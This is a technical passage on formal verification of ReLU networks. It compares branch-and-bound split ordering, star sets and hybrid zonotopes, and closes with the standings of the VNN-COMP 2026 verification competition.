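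The order of the splits can make a large difference. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate this with the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_1 \in [-1,1],\ x_2 \in [0,1],$$

and ask whether the output can be $-0.5$ or less. If the verifier splits on the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$ first, the branch with $x_1 \le 0$ is finished at once, because $x_1 - x_2$ is then also at most 0 and the output is 0. If it splits on the other neuron first, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$ remains undecided in the branch with $x_1 \le x_2$ and the verifier has to split again. (Swisa and Katz say that this neuron stays undecided in both branches, but $x_1 \ge x_2$ implies $x_1 \ge 0$.)

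With $N$ unstable neurons there can be $2^N$ branches, although many of them are usually empty. A layer of $N$ neurons divides a region with $d$ inputs into at most

$$\binom N0 + \binom N1 + \dots + \binom Nd$$

parts with different combinations of active neurons. For 200 neurons this is 201 with one input, 20,101 with two and about 2.6 billion with five. Later layers divide these parts further. The number of branches therefore depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of neurons, and pruning has to remove most of them.

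Swisa and Katz trained a program by reinforcement learning to choose the next split, and built it into the verifier Marabou. Compared with Marabou's fixed rules, it cut average verification time on the ACAS Xu networks by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the setting, after about two hours of training for each type of query. This helps when verifying many properties of one network, but the worst case is still exponential.

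Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of branches. For a network that computes the maximum of $d$ inputs by comparing them one after another, Mao and colleagues show that branch and bound that relaxes each neuron separately needs $2^{d-1}$ branches to guarantee exact bounds, which is 524,288 for $d = 20$. The tightest layerwise relaxation needs no splitting. These counts are for exact bounds, and a verifier that only has to prove a property can often stop much earlier.

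To remove the error that a convex set introduces at a cut, the verifier has to branch before the cut. Suppose it passes the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ across the cut, then splits on the later neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$. In the branch with $h_1 \ge h_2$, the output is $h_2$, which can still be 0.5. Branching after the cut removes only the errors of the second part, which was already exact here. Branching on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ before the cut gives two segments and the correct output, if the verifier keeps the segments separate. The same limit applies to the method of Li and colleagues, who pass a box to an Ising machine, because even a perfect search of the second part cannot exclude the spurious points in the box.

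### Unions of star sets

A star set, like a zonotope, contains the points given by a centre plus a weighted sum of vectors, but any list of linear inequalities can constrain the weights, instead of each weight ranging over $[-1,1]$. A single bounded star set is a convex polytope. At an unstable ReLU, an exact analysis divides the star set into two, one for each sign of the neuron's input, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the negative one.

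In the example, the values before ReLU are $(a, -a)$ with $-1 \le a \le 1$. Splitting on the sign of the first neuron's input also fixes the sign of the second's, so applying both ReLUs gives $(a, 0)$ for $a \ge 0$ and $(0, -a)$ for $a \le 0$. The union of these two pieces is exactly the hidden set. The weight $a$ is still the input $x$, so the pieces also keep the link between the hidden values and the input.

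The number of star sets can double with every unstable neuron, as in branch and bound, and the verifier has to solve linear programs to find which neurons are unstable on each set. When the network is cut into two parts, the verifier keeps the first part's star sets as a list and has to run each one through the second part. The sets are independent, so this work is easy to run in parallel.

Programs therefore avoid exact star sets where they can. The tool NNV, as described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), first runs the network on sampled inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose convex approximation, then a tighter one, and uses exact star sets only if both fail and the problem is small enough. If a property is false, the exact analysis can return all the inputs that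 violate it, not just one.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope can hold both pieces of the hidden set at once. With one binary noise symbol $b$, equal to $-1$ or $1$, the set consists of all points that satisfy

$$0 \le h_1 \le \tfrac{1+b}{2}, \qquad 0 \le h_2 \le \tfrac{1-b}{2}.$$

For $b = 1$ this is the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and for $b = -1$ it is the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$. One set represents both segments at a cut, so the verifier doesn't have to keep a list of pieces. The exact search over $b$ can take exponential time. If a program avoids that search by letting $b$ take every value between $-1$ and $1$, the set becomes the triangle again, which includes $(0.5, 0.5)$ at $b = 0$.

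In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2025) reduce the number of binary symbols in two ways, one of which is to treat only some unstable neurons exactly. For an unstable neuron with input interval $[l,u]$, they keep the exact graph of ReLU if the ratio of the smaller of $|l|$ and $u$ to the larger exceeds a parameter $\gamma$, and otherwise they use the triangle. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 takes the method from treating every neuron exactly to using the triangle for every unstable one. This rule concentrates the binary symbols on neurons whose intervals are nearly centred on zero, where the triangle is loosest for a given width.

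The program also deletes neurons with little influence on the next layer. It multiplies the width of a neuron's output interval by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. If the product is below a limit, it removes the neuron and adds the interval of its possible contributions to the next layer. This amounts to boxing a single neuron, so it loses only correlations that have little effect on the next layer.

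The experiments used two convolutional networks for MNIST, with 1,000 images each. Every pixel at or above a threshold could take any value from 0 to a small maximum, on a pixel scale that goes up to 255. The table gives the share of images for which each method proved that the class stays the same, and the average time per image.

| Network | Threshold | Maximum | Hybrid zonotope | α-CROWN | Time, hybrid zonotope | Time, α-CROWN |
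|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 245 | 2.55 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.51 s | 0.26 s |
| Small | 230 | 3.8 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.71 s | 0.34 s |
| Small | 200 | 12.75 | 69.2% | 67.9% | 1.75 s | 0.59 s |
| Large | 245 | 2.55 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0.81 s | 0.32 s |
| Large | 230 | 3.8 | 80.5% | 80.4% | 1.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Large | 200 | 12.75 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 3.60 s | 0.66 s |

Non-convex sets made almost no difference for small perturbations. For the largest perturbations, Zhang and Xu used them to verify 13 more images on the small network and 21 more on the large one, and verification took three to five and a half times as long. They compared their method only with α-CROWN, which does not branch, so the test doesn't show whether hybrid zonotopes are better than branch and bound.

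On a larger network for CIFAR-10, deleting neurons reduced their number from 62,464 to 3,295 for a perturbation of 0.001 and to 3,812 for 0.01. The paper gives an average computing time of 3.19 seconds but not the share of images verified, so it is unclear how much precision the method lost.

### Standing in the 2026 competition

Most of the leading verifiers combine fast convex bounds with some form of splitting. VNN-COMP 2026 ranked 13 tools in results presented that July. The table lists those that best show the different approaches.

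| Place | Tool | Bounds or sets | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with cutting planes | branch and bound on neurons |
| 2 | vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets | branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes | inputs for small networks, neurons for larger ones |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | convex bounds and linear programs | neurons, with methods from logic solvers |
| 5 | NNV | star sets | exact splitting where possible |
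| 6 | CORA | zonotopes | inputs and neurons together |
| 9 | SuperSimple | linear bounds | none |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets | exact splitting where needed |

α,β-CROWN builds the condition for each branch directly into its linear bounds, so it can process many branches on a graphics card without solving a linear program for each. For smaller networks it can also use mixed-integer programming.

The ranking is only indirect evidence about ways of splitting. A tool's total is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks, so tools that enter more benchmarks have an advantage. SuperSimple, a basic program that Ladner and colleagues included as a baseline, entered all of them and finished ahead of nnenum, which can give exact answers for ReLU networks but entered only 12. The competition also tests whole networks, so it doesn't measure how much precision these tools would lose if they had to merge their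 branches at a cut.
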